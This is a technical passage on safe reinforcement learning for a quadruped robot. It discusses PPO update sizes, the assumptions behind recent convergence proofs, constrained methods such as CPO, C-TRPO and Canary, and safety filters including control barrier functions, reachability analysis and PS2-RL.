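An engineer can't tell from the use of PPO or the value of c whether a controller's updates were small. The average KL divergence often stayed low in tuned runs with small networks, but PPO doesn't guarantee this in other runs.

### What the 2026 convergence proofs assume

Two recent papers prove that versions of PPO converge. In both, convergence means the gradient of the expected return becomes small, so small changes to the parameters would not improve the policy much.

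In *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) treat each update as one correct policy-gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. They prove that the bias is at most a constant times the distance the parameters have moved since the data were collected. If the learning rate is small enough, the error from the extra steps is limited, and the smallest expected squared gradient reached during training is below an explicit bound.

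More training shrinks only part of that bound. One of the terms that don't shrink is 12T²Π²b², where T is the episode length, Π limits how sharply log-probabilities respond to the parameters, and b is the bias of the advantage estimates. With T = 1,000, Π = 1 and b = 0.01, this term equals 1,200. Döring and colleagues call their constants "huge" and present the result as a source of structural understanding.

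The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a finite Π. The quadruped meets neither assumption, because its commands are continuous and the log-probability of a Gaussian changes without limit as actions get further from the mean. The analysis also clips every ratio outside the range, whatever the sign of the advantage, so it leaves out the correction that the minimum in PPO's objective preserves.

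*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the critic in its analysis, which has to keep up with a changing policy. Under the paper's assumptions and with suitable settings, the average squared gradient and the critic's average error both shrink in proportion to the number of updates raised to the power −2/5. Halving them takes about 11 times as many episodes.

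Su and colleagues' most important assumption for safety is that the average KL divergence from the old policy stays within a budget κ at every gradient step. The measurements show that clipping doesn't ensure this, so the theorem assumes what an engineer would want clipping to provide. They add that an ordinary KL check on sampled data doesn't establish the assumption either. They also require a minimum probability for every action and a critic that can represent the true values, and they state that the guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural PPO.

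The theorem's bound on the average squared gradient is also loose. With κ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps per episode, one term of the bound is about 340G²A², where G is the upper limit on the size of the gradient of the log-probabilities and A is the upper limit on the size of the advantages. The squared gradient can't exceed G²A² even without the theorem, so the bound adds no information at these settings.

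In the analysis, the error that clipping introduces is bounded by a term that grows roughly as κ/c², so a smaller clipping range does not necessarily make updates more cautious. A narrow range removes more samples from the gradient, and the gradient of the remaining samples may point in a different direction from that of the whole batch.

### Why convergence does not limit harm

Even if all of these assumptions held and the bounds were tight, the robot could still fall far too often during training, because one theorem concerns the best point reached and the other an average over the run. Suppose that in 30 of its 3,000 training rounds, the quadruped uses a policy that makes it fall in every episode. At about 98 episodes a round, it would fall some 2,950 times in those rounds, ten times the total that the owner's limit would allow for all of training. The average gradient could still be small,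 because those rounds are only 1% of the run.

A bad policy can also have a small gradient. If a robot falls immediately, and would still do so after any small change to the policy's parameters, the gradient is close to zero and training has technically converged. Like TRPO's theorem, both results cover only reward.

### Monitoring and limiting each update

Since the objective does not limit the size of an update, engineers have to measure it. The largest and smallest ratios in the batch and the share of ratios outside the clipping range are easy to record, but engineers need a baseline for each machine to interpret them, as the twelve-joint example shows. The KL divergence is easier to compare between machines. For Gaussian policies, engineers can calculate it exactly from the two networks' outputs, without running the robot.

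That makes it practical to keep a fixed set of held-out states and check the KL divergence on it after every update. The set should include rare and dangerous states, such as the quadruped off balance or recovering from a shove. The log should include the largest divergence as well as the average. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?*, stress that the average KL divergence can be small while a few ratios are extreme.

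Early stopping uses these measurements to end the passes over a batch once the policy has moved too far. Sun and colleagues removed clipping altogether and stopped when the average distance of the ratios from 1 exceeded 0.25. Their method kept the ratios bounded and clearly beat PPO on four of the standard tasks. Adding a KL threshold of 0.01 to ordinary PPO also bounded the ratios and improved the return on several tasks. When only the mean of a Gaussian moves, an average distance of 0.25 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.05.

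The check comes after the step, however, so it can detect an overshoot but not undo it. On hardware, it is safer to save the old parameters, test the new ones on the held-out states, and restore the old ones if the divergence is too large. TRPO's final check on each step is similar.

Another option is to adapt the step size. Schulman and colleagues describe a rule for a KL penalty that doubles the penalty when the divergence is more than 1.5 times its target and halves it when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. They used a similar rule to adjust the learning rate of a plain policy gradient. These rules correct only the next update. Some updates missed the KL target by a wide margin, though Schulman and colleagues describe them as rare.

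Several methods change the objective so that it does pull the policy back. Simple Policy Optimization maximises

ρA − |A| (ρ − 1)² / (2c)

which peaks at a ratio of 1 + c for a good action and 1 − c for a bad one. In the one-joint example, where the ratio had jumped to 1.46, the slope of this objective is about −1.3, so the next step moves the ratio back towards 1.2. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the average deviation stayed below 0.2 on all six tasks, with three layers or seven. The return was higher than PPO's on all six tasks with seven layers, but lower on three of the six with three layers.

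Wang and colleagues tested a similar "rollback" and a version that applies a penalty when the KL divergence, rather than the ratio, exceeds a limit. They prove that the KL version never reduces the expected return, but the proof assumes an exact optimum and a penalty coefficient that, at γ = 0.99, is 39,600 times the largest advantage. Trivedi and colleagues use the square root of the ratio in two methods. One clips it, which leaves the same flat regions as PPO, and the other penalises its distance from 1, which pulls outlying ratios back towards 1.

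None of these objectives changes what happens in states outside the batch, and each compares the new policy only with the previous one. At a KL divergence of 0.01 per update, 3,000 updates in the same direction could move every joint's mean by more than 120 standard deviations. Limiting the total change requires comparing the new policy with a fixed policy that is known to be safe.

### How a bad update shows itself

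The training objective is a poor warning sign because it usually goes up during a bad update. When Xie and colleagues optimised several objectives on the same batch, PPO achieved the highest surrogate value and the most extreme ratios. The first signs of a bad update are more often a jump in the KL divergence between one pass over the data and the next, a growing share of samples with no gradient, or a sudden fall in the policy's standard deviation.

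The effects of an overly large update on behaviour appear only in the next batch, after the new policy has run. Episodes get shorter, the return drops, and the critic's errors rise because the robot reaches states that the critic has rarely seen. In a simulator, the engineer can restore an earlier copy of the network and lower the learning rate, but on a real machine the new policy may already have caused damage.

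A moderate increase in falls is much harder to notice. If an update raises the quadruped's fall rate from 1 in 1,000 episodes to 1 in 100, the next batch of 98 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no falls. The return would hardly change, and an engineer watching the usual training curves would probably accept the update.

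## Training under a cost limit

TRPO and PPO don't enforce the quadruped's cost limit d unless an engineer builds it into the update. The simplest way is to subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but the right multiple is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe strip. The ant earned reward but incurred very high costs when the penalty was 1 per unit of cost, and raising the penalty to 5 kept costs low but prevented it from learning to earn any reward.

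### Learning a price for cost

Lagrangian methods treat the penalty as a price and adjust it during training. The policy update tries to increase

J(π) − ν × (J_C(π) − d)

where ν is the price, and a second update changes the price:

ν_new = max(0, ν + η × (J_C(π) − d))

Here η is the price's learning rate. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose a faster gait earns the quadruped one more unit of reward for each extra fall per 1,000 episodes, and each policy update changes the fall rate by 1 − ν. The correct value of ν is then 1, because it keeps the fall rate constant. Training starts at the limit of 1 fall per 1,000 episodes, with ν = 0 and η = 0.5. The updates to the fall rate and ν both use the values from the previous row.

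| Updates completed | Falls per 1,000 episodes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.875 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.375 |

The first update doubles the fall rate because falls carry no penalty. The penalty stays at 0 because the old policy was exactly at the limit. The second update raises the penalty only to 0.5, so the third update still makes the robot fall more. The fall rate starts to drop in the fourth update, when the penalty has passed 1, but by then the penalty is rising too fast. It stays above 1 until update 12, and the robot uses its slowest gait until then. At update 15 the fall rate exceeds the limit again.

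This example assumes the algorithm knows the fall rate. A batch of 98 episodes usually contains no fall, so the penalty per fall drops by up to 0.5. A batch with one fall gives an estimated rate of 10 per 1,000 and raises the penalty by 4.6. Most of the change in the penalty near the limit is therefore noise.

Achiam and colleagues saw this lag in their Lagrangian baseline. The ant stayed roughly within its cost limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Its cost then spiked because the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight of the cost penalty, could not rise fast enough. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler point-shaped robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, note that the multiplier oscillates less under PID control, which also reacts to the size and trend of the current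 violation. A limit of zero causes a different problem. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that the multiplier can then never fall, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

### Solving for the price at every update

CPO calculates a new price for each update instead of learning one gradually. It takes the gradient g of the reward, the gradient b of the cost and the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, and looks for the parameter change Δ that solves

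maximise g·Δ, subject to (J_C(π) − d) + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ κ

The matrix H describes how quickly KL divergence grows as the parameters change, and κ is the size of the trust region. The solution has the form Δ = H⁻¹(g − νb)/λ, where ν is the multiplier on the cost constraint and λ scales the step to fit the trust region.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters. Increasing either one raises the reward at the same rate, but only increasing the first raises the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius 1.

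| Current cost | Step CPO takes | Change in cost | Change in reward | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 below the limit | (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | +1.4 | 0.25 |
| At the limit | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 0.5 above | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | +0.37 | 1.58 |
| 1.2 above | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | none |

The multiplier adjusts immediately, which removes the lag. In the last row, no step inside the circle can get back to the limit, so CPO takes its recovery step, which doesn't use the reward. The first row shows that CPO will use up its whole remaining margin in one update. If the estimates of cost or of b are slightly too low, the new policy exceeds the limit.

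Achiam and colleagues added a safety factor for this reason. A second network predicts the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps (20 for the ant and the humanoid), and CPO adds this probability to the cost. On the quadruped, 20 steps would give 0.4 seconds of warning.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on a point-shaped robot, an ant and a simple humanoid. All three had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, and the first two also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. On the point robot's tasks, the cost followed the limit almost exactly. CPO also brought the cost close to the limit on the ant and humanoid tasks, while the Lagrangian baseline, which used the same trust region, often overshot or undershot it. TRPO, trained without a cost limit, exceeded the limit on every task.

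Most of these curves include the predicted part of the cost, which is the quantity CPO was controlling. In a separate comparison on the true cost, the predictor removed nearly all of CPO's remaining excess. The limits were also loose by the quadruped owner's standards. On the circle tasks they were 5 or 10, with a cost of 1 for each step outside the strip. The experiments therefore show that CPO can hold a frequent cost near a target, but not that it can hold a rare failure to one in 1,000.

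### Keeping a margin

A good optimiser will usually finish at the cost limit. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider tasks with finitely many states and actions. They prove that if every policy with the highest possible reward breaks the limit, then every best policy within the limit uses the whole cost budget, because a policy with budget left over could be mixed with a riskier one to earn more reward. Their algorithm therefore deliberately raises the cost when a policy is safely inside the limit. This is reasonable when the limit is on energy use, but a poor idea when it is on falls by a robot learning on hardware. For falls, an engineer should set the training limit well below the real requirement.

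C-TRPO, the method that Milosevic and colleagues propose, changes the shape of the trust region so that steps towards the limit count as longer. If the policy's cost is m below the limit and an update is predicted to raise it by a, C-TRPO adds to the KL divergence β times

(m − a) ln((m − a)/m) + a

and treats any update with a greater than m as infinitely far away. With β = 1 and a trust region of 0.01, a policy with a margin of 1 can raise its predicted cost by at most 0.14 in one update. With a margin of 0.1 the most it can add is 0.04. CPO could use the full margin in both cases, if the KL limit allowed it.

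Milosevic and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their algorithm never leaves the safe set if it starts there. The proof assumes that the parameters change continuously, that the costs are known exactly and that the policy class can represent any policy. The practical algorithm takes finite steps with estimated costs, so it can still cross the limit and needs a recovery step like CPO's. Once over the limit, it keeps reducing the cost to 80% of the limit so that it doesn't stay close to the limit.

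*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) presents IP3O, a version of PPO that creates a margin by penalizing a policy before it reaches the cost limit. Above the limit, the penalty is proportional to the excess x. Below the limit, where x is negative, the slope of the penalty is multiplied by exp(x/a), where a controls how far below the limit the penalty still matters. At a = 0.5, the slope is 37% of its full value for a policy 0.5 below the limit, and less than 1% for a policy 2.5 below.

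Hazra and colleagues state that a large enough penalty leaves the best constrained policy unchanged, but a one-parameter example contradicts this. If reward rises at a constant rate with cost, and the penalty's full slope is ten times that rate, the objective peaks where the penalty's slope has fallen to a tenth of its full value. At a = 0.5, this is about 1.15 below the limit. The method gives up a little reward for that margin, which is often worthwhile for a safety limit.

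In the paper's tests, with a cost limit of 25, IP3O had the lowest violations overall on two of three benchmark suites and came close to the best on the third. On a simulated cheetah and humanoid, setting the parameter a to 0.5 kept the cost within the limit, while setting it to 0.1 earned more reward but often exceeded the limit.

### Violations during training and at the end

A benchmark that reports only the final policy leaves out the harm done during training. Milosevic and colleagues therefore also measured cost regret, which adds up the amount by which the policy in each training round exceeded the limit. Rounds below the limit do not reduce the total. In the hand-worked price example, the cost regret after seven updates is 7.75 falls per 1,000 episodes, although the last two policies cause no falls.

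The C-TRPO paper compares the method with nine others on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots must avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds. C-TRPO's final policies met the cost limit and earned about as much reward as the leading methods, while CPO's slightly exceeded the limit. A Lagrangian version of TRPO also finished within the limit, but with much higher cost regret. P3O, a PPO variant with a fixed penalty, had the lowest cost regret, but it stayed far below the limit and earned less reward.

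Wagner and colleagues tested many of the same methods with a cost limit of zero and got very different results for C-TRPO. They trained for 20 million steps and measured results over the most recent 50 episodes. The table shows two of their seven tasks: Point Goal, where a robot navigates among many hazards, and Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot must not exceed a speed limit.

| Method | Point Goal reward | Point Goal episodes with no violation | Hopper reward | Hopper episodes with no violation |
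|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% | 860 | 100% |
| PPO with a learned price | 2.8 | 47% | 890 | 58% |
| TRPO with a learned price | 0.1 | 79% | 160 | 60% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% | 880 | 100% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 88% | 4 | 100% |

The cost limit explains most of the disagreement. C-TRPO's trust region requires a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy meets that condition when the limit is zero. C-TRPO can then do little except take recovery steps, which ignore reward. CPO has a similar problem whenever it cannot reach a zero-cost policy. Wagner and colleagues found that the updates of both methods were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it.

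SB-TRPO, the paper's own method, requires each update to achieve only part of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region (75% in these tests) and uses the remaining freedom to favor reward. In the two-parameter example, starting 1.2 above the limit, the exact version of this rule would take the step (−0.75, 0.66). This cuts the cost by 0.75 and the reward by 0.09, whereas CPO's recovery step cuts the reward by 1. The code instead mixes a pure reward step with a pure cost step, which takes less computation. The resulting step is (−0.75, 0.10), which cuts the reward by 0.65.

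This gives a better compromise on the harder tasks, but Point Goal policies trained this way still broke the rule in about one episode in three. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment. They don't address safety during training, so their figures don't count the violations that occurred while each method was learning. Each team was testing its own method, so the results it reports for rival methods are probably more informative than those for its own.

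### Limiting the chance of a very bad episode

Canary, the method that Tangri and Calliess propose, limits the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds a threshold ℓ. For a cost with mean μ below ℓ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

To guarantee a probability of at most 2% that the cost exceeds the threshold, the mean cost must be seven standard deviations below it. This margin is very cautious because the inequality must hold for every possible distribution. Assuming that costs follow a normal distribution would allow a smaller margin, but on one of the paper's tasks it would have understated the true risk by a factor of about two million.

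In that task, an ant has a limited battery. Averaged over the second half of training and 30 random seeds, Canary's policies exceeded the battery budget in 0.2% of episodes, against a target of 2%. CPO, given a cost of 1 for every episode over budget, exceeded it in 3.0%. A version of CPO that limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes exceeded it in 3.8%, and ordinary PPO in 69%. But Canary earned less reward, 81 compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for PPO. Canary also had the lowest violation rate on a navigation task and an icy-lake puzzle, though 13% of its training runs on each missed the target.

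Canary's other advantage is that it learns from every episode with some cost, while a yes-or-no cost gives information only when the threshold is crossed. This makes no difference for the quadruped, because only episodes with a fall have any cost.

### Paying for a guarantee with episodes

None of the methods described so far guarantees that the next policy will be within the limit when step sizes are realistic and costs are estimated. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, prove such a guarantee, which holds with a probability the user chooses if the algorithm samples enough episodes.

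Write V for the expected cost minus its limit, so that a safe policy has V ≤ 0. Robust Safe Gradient Flow looks for the direction ξ closest to the reward gradient that satisfies

pV + ∇V·ξ + (q/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

and then moves the parameters by hξ, where h is a small step size. The settings p and q are positive. The first term lets the cost rise only in proportion to the margin that remains, and the last reserves room for error that grows with the step. In the two-parameter example with p = q = 1, a policy at the limit moves in the direction (−0.11, 0.45), slightly back from the limit, where CPO would move along it.

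It takes one line to see why the next policy is safe when the costs are exact. Suppose the slope of V changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. Then

V_new ≤ V + h∇V·ξ + (L/2)h²‖ξ‖² ≤ (1 − hp)V − (h/2)(q − Lh)‖ξ‖²

If h is at most 1/p and at most q/L, neither term on the right is positive, so V_new ≤ 0. When the costs and gradients are estimated, the errors must be small enough to keep the right-hand side at or below zero. The number of episodes needed therefore depends on the step size, the margin and the confidence the user wants.

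Each update needs estimates of both the cost and the gradients, and the cost estimate alone can require a great many episodes. Mestres and colleagues show that, with N episodes from the current policy, the cost estimate is within e of the true value with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−e²N/2φ²), where φ is an upper limit on the cost of an episode. For the quadruped, φ is 1. Estimating the cost to within 0.0005, half the owner's limit, at 95% confidence then takes about 30 million episodes, or 19 years of walking, for one update. A calculation that uses the rarity of falls reduces this to around 10,000 episodes, which is still about 100 ordinary batches.

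The algorithm can reuse episodes from earlier policies, but on long tasks this helps very little. Each old episode must be weighted by the product of the probability ratios of all its actions. If the log-probabilities of the two policies differ by 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the weight can be as large as 22,000. The theory also requires a minimum probability for every action, which an ordinary Gaussian policy doesn't have. Mestres and colleagues demonstrate the method on a navigation example and on balancing a pole on a cart. The guarantee is practical mainly for short tasks like these, with small policies and frequent feedback about cost.

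### Choosing a method

If all training happens in a simulator, violations during training are harmless, and a learned penalty weight is a sensible first choice because it is easy to add to PPO. It helps to save several policies and choose among them by measured failure rate, since training can cycle between safer and less safe policies and the last one may be less safe. CPO and C-TRPO make more sense when excess cost during training matters and the limit is clearly above zero. Both work best from a starting policy that already meets the limit. SB-TRPO has better evidence for a limit of zero, and Canary directly targets the bad episodes when cost builds up over an episode.

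The choice of cost function often matters more than the choice of method. All of these algorithms learn which actions are dangerous from recorded costs. If a batch contains no falls and the cost critic has learned nothing from earlier ones, the estimated cost gradient is zero and every method behaves as though there were no limit. A failure predictor like CPO's can add cost to the steps before a fall, but it also has to learn from falls.

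An engineer can supply those examples in a simulator, or limit something that happens more often than a fall, such as a large body tilt or a slipping foot. The robot then gets useful feedback in every batch. But a limit on tilt may not prevent every fall, because a robot that trips over a kerb may not have tilted much beforehand. Alternatively, the engineer can use knowledge that doesn't come from failures, such as a model of how the robot moves. A filter needs such a model to check each action before it reaches the motors.

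## Building a safety filter that overrides unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and can override any action. Its check does not depend on how the policy learned, so a guarantee about the filter covers an untrained network as well as a trained one. The guarantee is limited by how well the engineer knows how the machine moves.

### States from which the machine can stay safe

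A robot moving towards a wall can become unable to avoid a collision before it breaks any rule. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. For example, if a cart is rolling towards a wall at 1.5 m/s and its brakes can decelerate it at 2 m/s², it needs 1.5²/(2 × 2), or 0.56 m, to stop. It is therefore safe 1 m from the wall, but at the same speed 0.5 m away, it can no longer stop in time.

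A control-invariant set is a set of states from which some allowed action always keeps the machine inside the set. For the cart, the largest such set that avoids the wall contains every state with

distance to the wall ≥ v² / (2b)

where v is the speed towards the wall and b is the strongest braking. On the boundary, full braking stops the cart exactly at the wall. The set of all states in which the cart is merely clear of the wall is not control-invariant, because a fast cart close to the wall cannot stay in it.

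If a filter allows only actions that keep the machine in a control-invariant set, at least one allowed action is always available, so a machine that starts inside the set never leaves it. Filter designs differ mainly in how they find the set and what they do with an action they reject.

### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture has a learned policy, a simpler trusted controller, and a switch between them. The learned policy normally drives the machine. If its next command would take the machine out of the region where the trusted controller can keep it safe, the system switches to the trusted controller. Aerospace engineers such as Hobbs and Feron call this kind of protection run time assurance (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

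For the cart, the trusted controller is full braking and the test is a single comparison. In general, the engineer must prove in advance that the trusted controller works from every state in the region. If the region is an ellipsoid in ten state variables, the test takes only about a hundred multiplications, regardless of the size of the policy network. The proof is harder, and for a complicated machine it may cover only a small region around a resting posture. If an engineer could prove the quadruped's trusted controller safe only for standing still, the switch would hand control to it as soon as the robot tried to walk.

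### Computing a shield from a discrete model

If the model has finitely many states, a computer can find the largest control-invariant set by working backwards. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a list of the unsafe states. It then adds every state from which every action could lead to a listed state, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The shield allows any action certain to avoid the listed states. In the paper's example, a drone flies between buildings in a wind that can push it off course. In one cell of the map, the drone could hit a building whether it flies north or east, so the shield keeps it out of that cell.

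Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten values per variable, a billion states cover only nine variables, and the quadruped's twelve joints need 24 for their angles and velocities alone. Engineers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, but this kind of shield is still better suited to choosing a route than to controlling joints.

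Where some risk is unavoidable, a probabilistic shield allows an action if the chance of failure within a set number of steps is at most ε, assuming the machine acts as safely as possible afterwards. Risk can still accumulate over repeated decisions. Könighofer and colleagues describe a four-step task with a risk limit of 10%, where each step offers a safe action and one with a 10% chance of failure. The shield allows the risky action every time because the agent could still act safely afterwards, so an agent that always takes it fails 34% of the time. Over the quadruped's 1,000 steps, a shield with ε = 0.001 could similarly allow a failure rate of 63%. It is therefore important to check whether a shield's stated probability applies to one decision or to the whole episode.

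### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h is positive inside a control-invariant set and zero on its boundary. The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt + λh ≥ 0

As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. For the cart, h is the distance to the wall minus v²/(2b), and the condition limits the acceleration u towards the wall:

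u ≤ b(λh/v − 1)

At a distance of 1 m and a speed of 1.5 m/s, h is 0.44. With λ = 5 per second, the policy may still accelerate at up to 0.9 m/s². With λ = 2 per second, it must already brake at 0.8 m/s² or more. Both settings require full braking on the boundary, but the filter intervenes earlier with the smaller λ.

On a machine with many motors, the filter looks for the action closest to the policy's that satisfies all the barrier conditions and motor limits. If the motor commands enter the equations of motion linearly, this search is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond.

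The engineer needs the equations of motion and a valid h, and the second is usually harder to get. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that a rule based only on geometry may leave the machine without any action strong enough to obey it later. The cart shows how this happens. A common barrier for position limits, which ignores the strength of the brakes, gives

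u ≤ −λv + (λ²/4) × distance

With λ = 10, the filter lets the cart hold 1.5 m/s until it is 0.6 m from the wall, and then requires braking that would peak at 2.8 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 2 m/s². Once the required braking exceeds that limit, no action satisfies the filter, and even with full braking the cart hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s.

Timing also matters, because the condition holds only at the moments when the filter runs. The Robohub researchers found that their step-by-step method always left small violations for this reason, although a faster control loop made them smaller.

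### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest control-invariant set from the equations of motion. For every state, it finds the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if it acts as well as possible from then on. The set contains every state where this value is zero or more, because the machine can stay safe from there. For the cart, the value is the distance left after full braking. For most machines, a computer has to calculate the value by working backwards in time over a grid of states. The method can also allow for bounded disturbances by assuming the worst one at every moment.

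A filter can let the policy act until the value is nearly zero and then apply the action that keeps the value highest. It can also use the value as a barrier function. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) treats the two techniques together.

The grid limits the method to small systems. With 100 points per variable, four variables need 100 million values and ten need 10²⁰. Kim and colleagues computed the set for a point robot with four state variables, as a reference for comparing filters that need less computation.

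### Simulating a backup plan at every step

Filters based on backup rollouts don't store the set. The engineer supplies a backup policy and a small terminal set in which that policy can keep the machine indefinitely, such as the states where it is standing still. At each check, the filter simulates one step of the learned policy followed by several seconds of the backup policy. If the simulated run breaks no rule and ends in the terminal set, the filter allows the learned policy's action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, which is safe because the previous check simulated that same manoeuvre.

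Suppose the cart's filter runs every 0.1 s and the policy commands a constant 1.5 m/s. The check passes at 1 m and at 0.85 m from the wall. At 0.7 m, one more step would leave only 0.55 m for braking, which is too short, so the filter brakes and the cart stops 14 cm from the wall.

This design is called model predictive shielding. Kim and colleagues compared it with two related methods, gatekeeper and backup control barrier functions. Gatekeeper tries many possible times for switching to the backup and lets the policy continue if any of them works. A backup control barrier function uses the simulated run to set up a quadratic program.

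In a hallway test of three safety filters, a robot had to reach a goal while a faster obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through. The backup plan was to move into a side pocket. With model predictive shielding and the backup barrier function, the robot kept retreating and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass once, then reached the goal. Gatekeeper kept the policy in control 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% for model predictive shielding and 28.8% for the backup barrier function. But gatekeeper's plans extended up to 22 seconds ahead, so its safety depended on predicting the obstacle's motion correctly for that long.

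Average computing times ranged from 1.3 to 28 milliseconds per decision. The largest system was a simulated car with eight state variables. All three designs need a model accurate enough to simulate several seconds of motion. A poor backup policy makes any of them too cautious.

### PS2-RL: a learned backup policy with a safety proof

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the backup policy while keeping the proof of safety. Its method, PS2-RL, starts from a small base set that an engineer can certify with standard control theory.

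The engineer chooses a state in which the machine can rest, such as a hover, and designs a linear controller that returns it there after a small disturbance. A matrix equation then gives a Lyapunov function, (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*), which measures how far the state x is from the resting state x*. The base set contains all states where this function is at most c. The engineer makes c small enough that the function always decreases under the true dynamics, and that the machine obeys the safety rule and stays within its motor limits.

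Next, a neural network learns to bring the machine into the base set from further away. The reward is βᴺ if the machine arrives safely after N steps, with β below 1 so that faster arrivals score higher, and zero if it breaks the rule on the way or never arrives. Nobody has to verify this network, because the filter simulates it from the current state at every step and relies on it only where the simulated run succeeds. If the network is badly trained, the filter accepts fewer states but is no less safe.

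The final component is a quadratic program that changes the task policy's action as little as possible while keeping the backup plan available. Yun and colleagues prove that if the machine starts in a state from which the backup plan succeeds, this program keeps it within the safety rule at every time step, whatever the task policy. The proof assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic. Safety between time steps also requires smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate.

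They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables describing its position, velocity and orientation. The quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that peaked at 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling, so perfect tracking would have broken the height limit. They trained each method ten times and ran 1,000 episodes with each trained policy. The position errors below are averages over the middle half of the results.

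| Method | Episodes with no violation | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large fixed penalty, no filter | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Learned price for cost | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The learned backup helped most near the ceiling, where it could recover from 69% of the tested states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one. The policy trained with a large penalty exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 mm and tracked the loop better than every filtered method except PS2-RL with a learned backup, but it had no safety guarantee. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from the trained PS2-RL policy, no episode was safe, so the drone would be unprotected if the filter failed at run time.

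Each decision took 0.62 ms on a data-centre graphics processor. Adding two side walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312 but the computing time only to 0.82 ms. The computation needed to simulate the backup grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, whereas the computation for a grid grows exponentially. On a simpler vehicle with three state variables and a longer backup horizon, the learned set covered 98% of the Hamilton-Jacobi set, which is the largest possible, in the cross-section checked.

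The simulator and the filter used the same equations, so the 10,000 safe episodes confirm that the software works as the theorem requires, but they are not evidence that a real drone would stay safe in a gust of wind. Yun and colleagues did no hardware tests and leave uncertain dynamics and camera-based rules to future work. The theory also assumes that forces change smoothly with the state, which is not true when one of the quadruped's feet hits the ground.

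### A barrier filter on real robots

In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a barrier filter on a seven-joint Kinova arm and the 19-joint Unitree H1 humanoid. The filter uses a quadratic program to compute joint accelerations that keep position, speed and torque within limits and prevent self-collision. When the arm started from an unfamiliar posture without the filter, its PPO policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered an emergency shutdown. With the filter, the arm stayed within its limits.

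The humanoid ran for about a minute in each mode. One version of the filter stayed as close as possible to the policy's torques, and the other to the accelerations those torques should produce. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torques | Filter matching accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
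| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version cut total violations by 92%, but nearly all of the reduction was in torque violations, which a simple cap on each motor's torque can also limit. Joint-speed violations fell only slightly with one version and rose with the other. Both versions eliminated all violations in simulation, where the model was almost exact.

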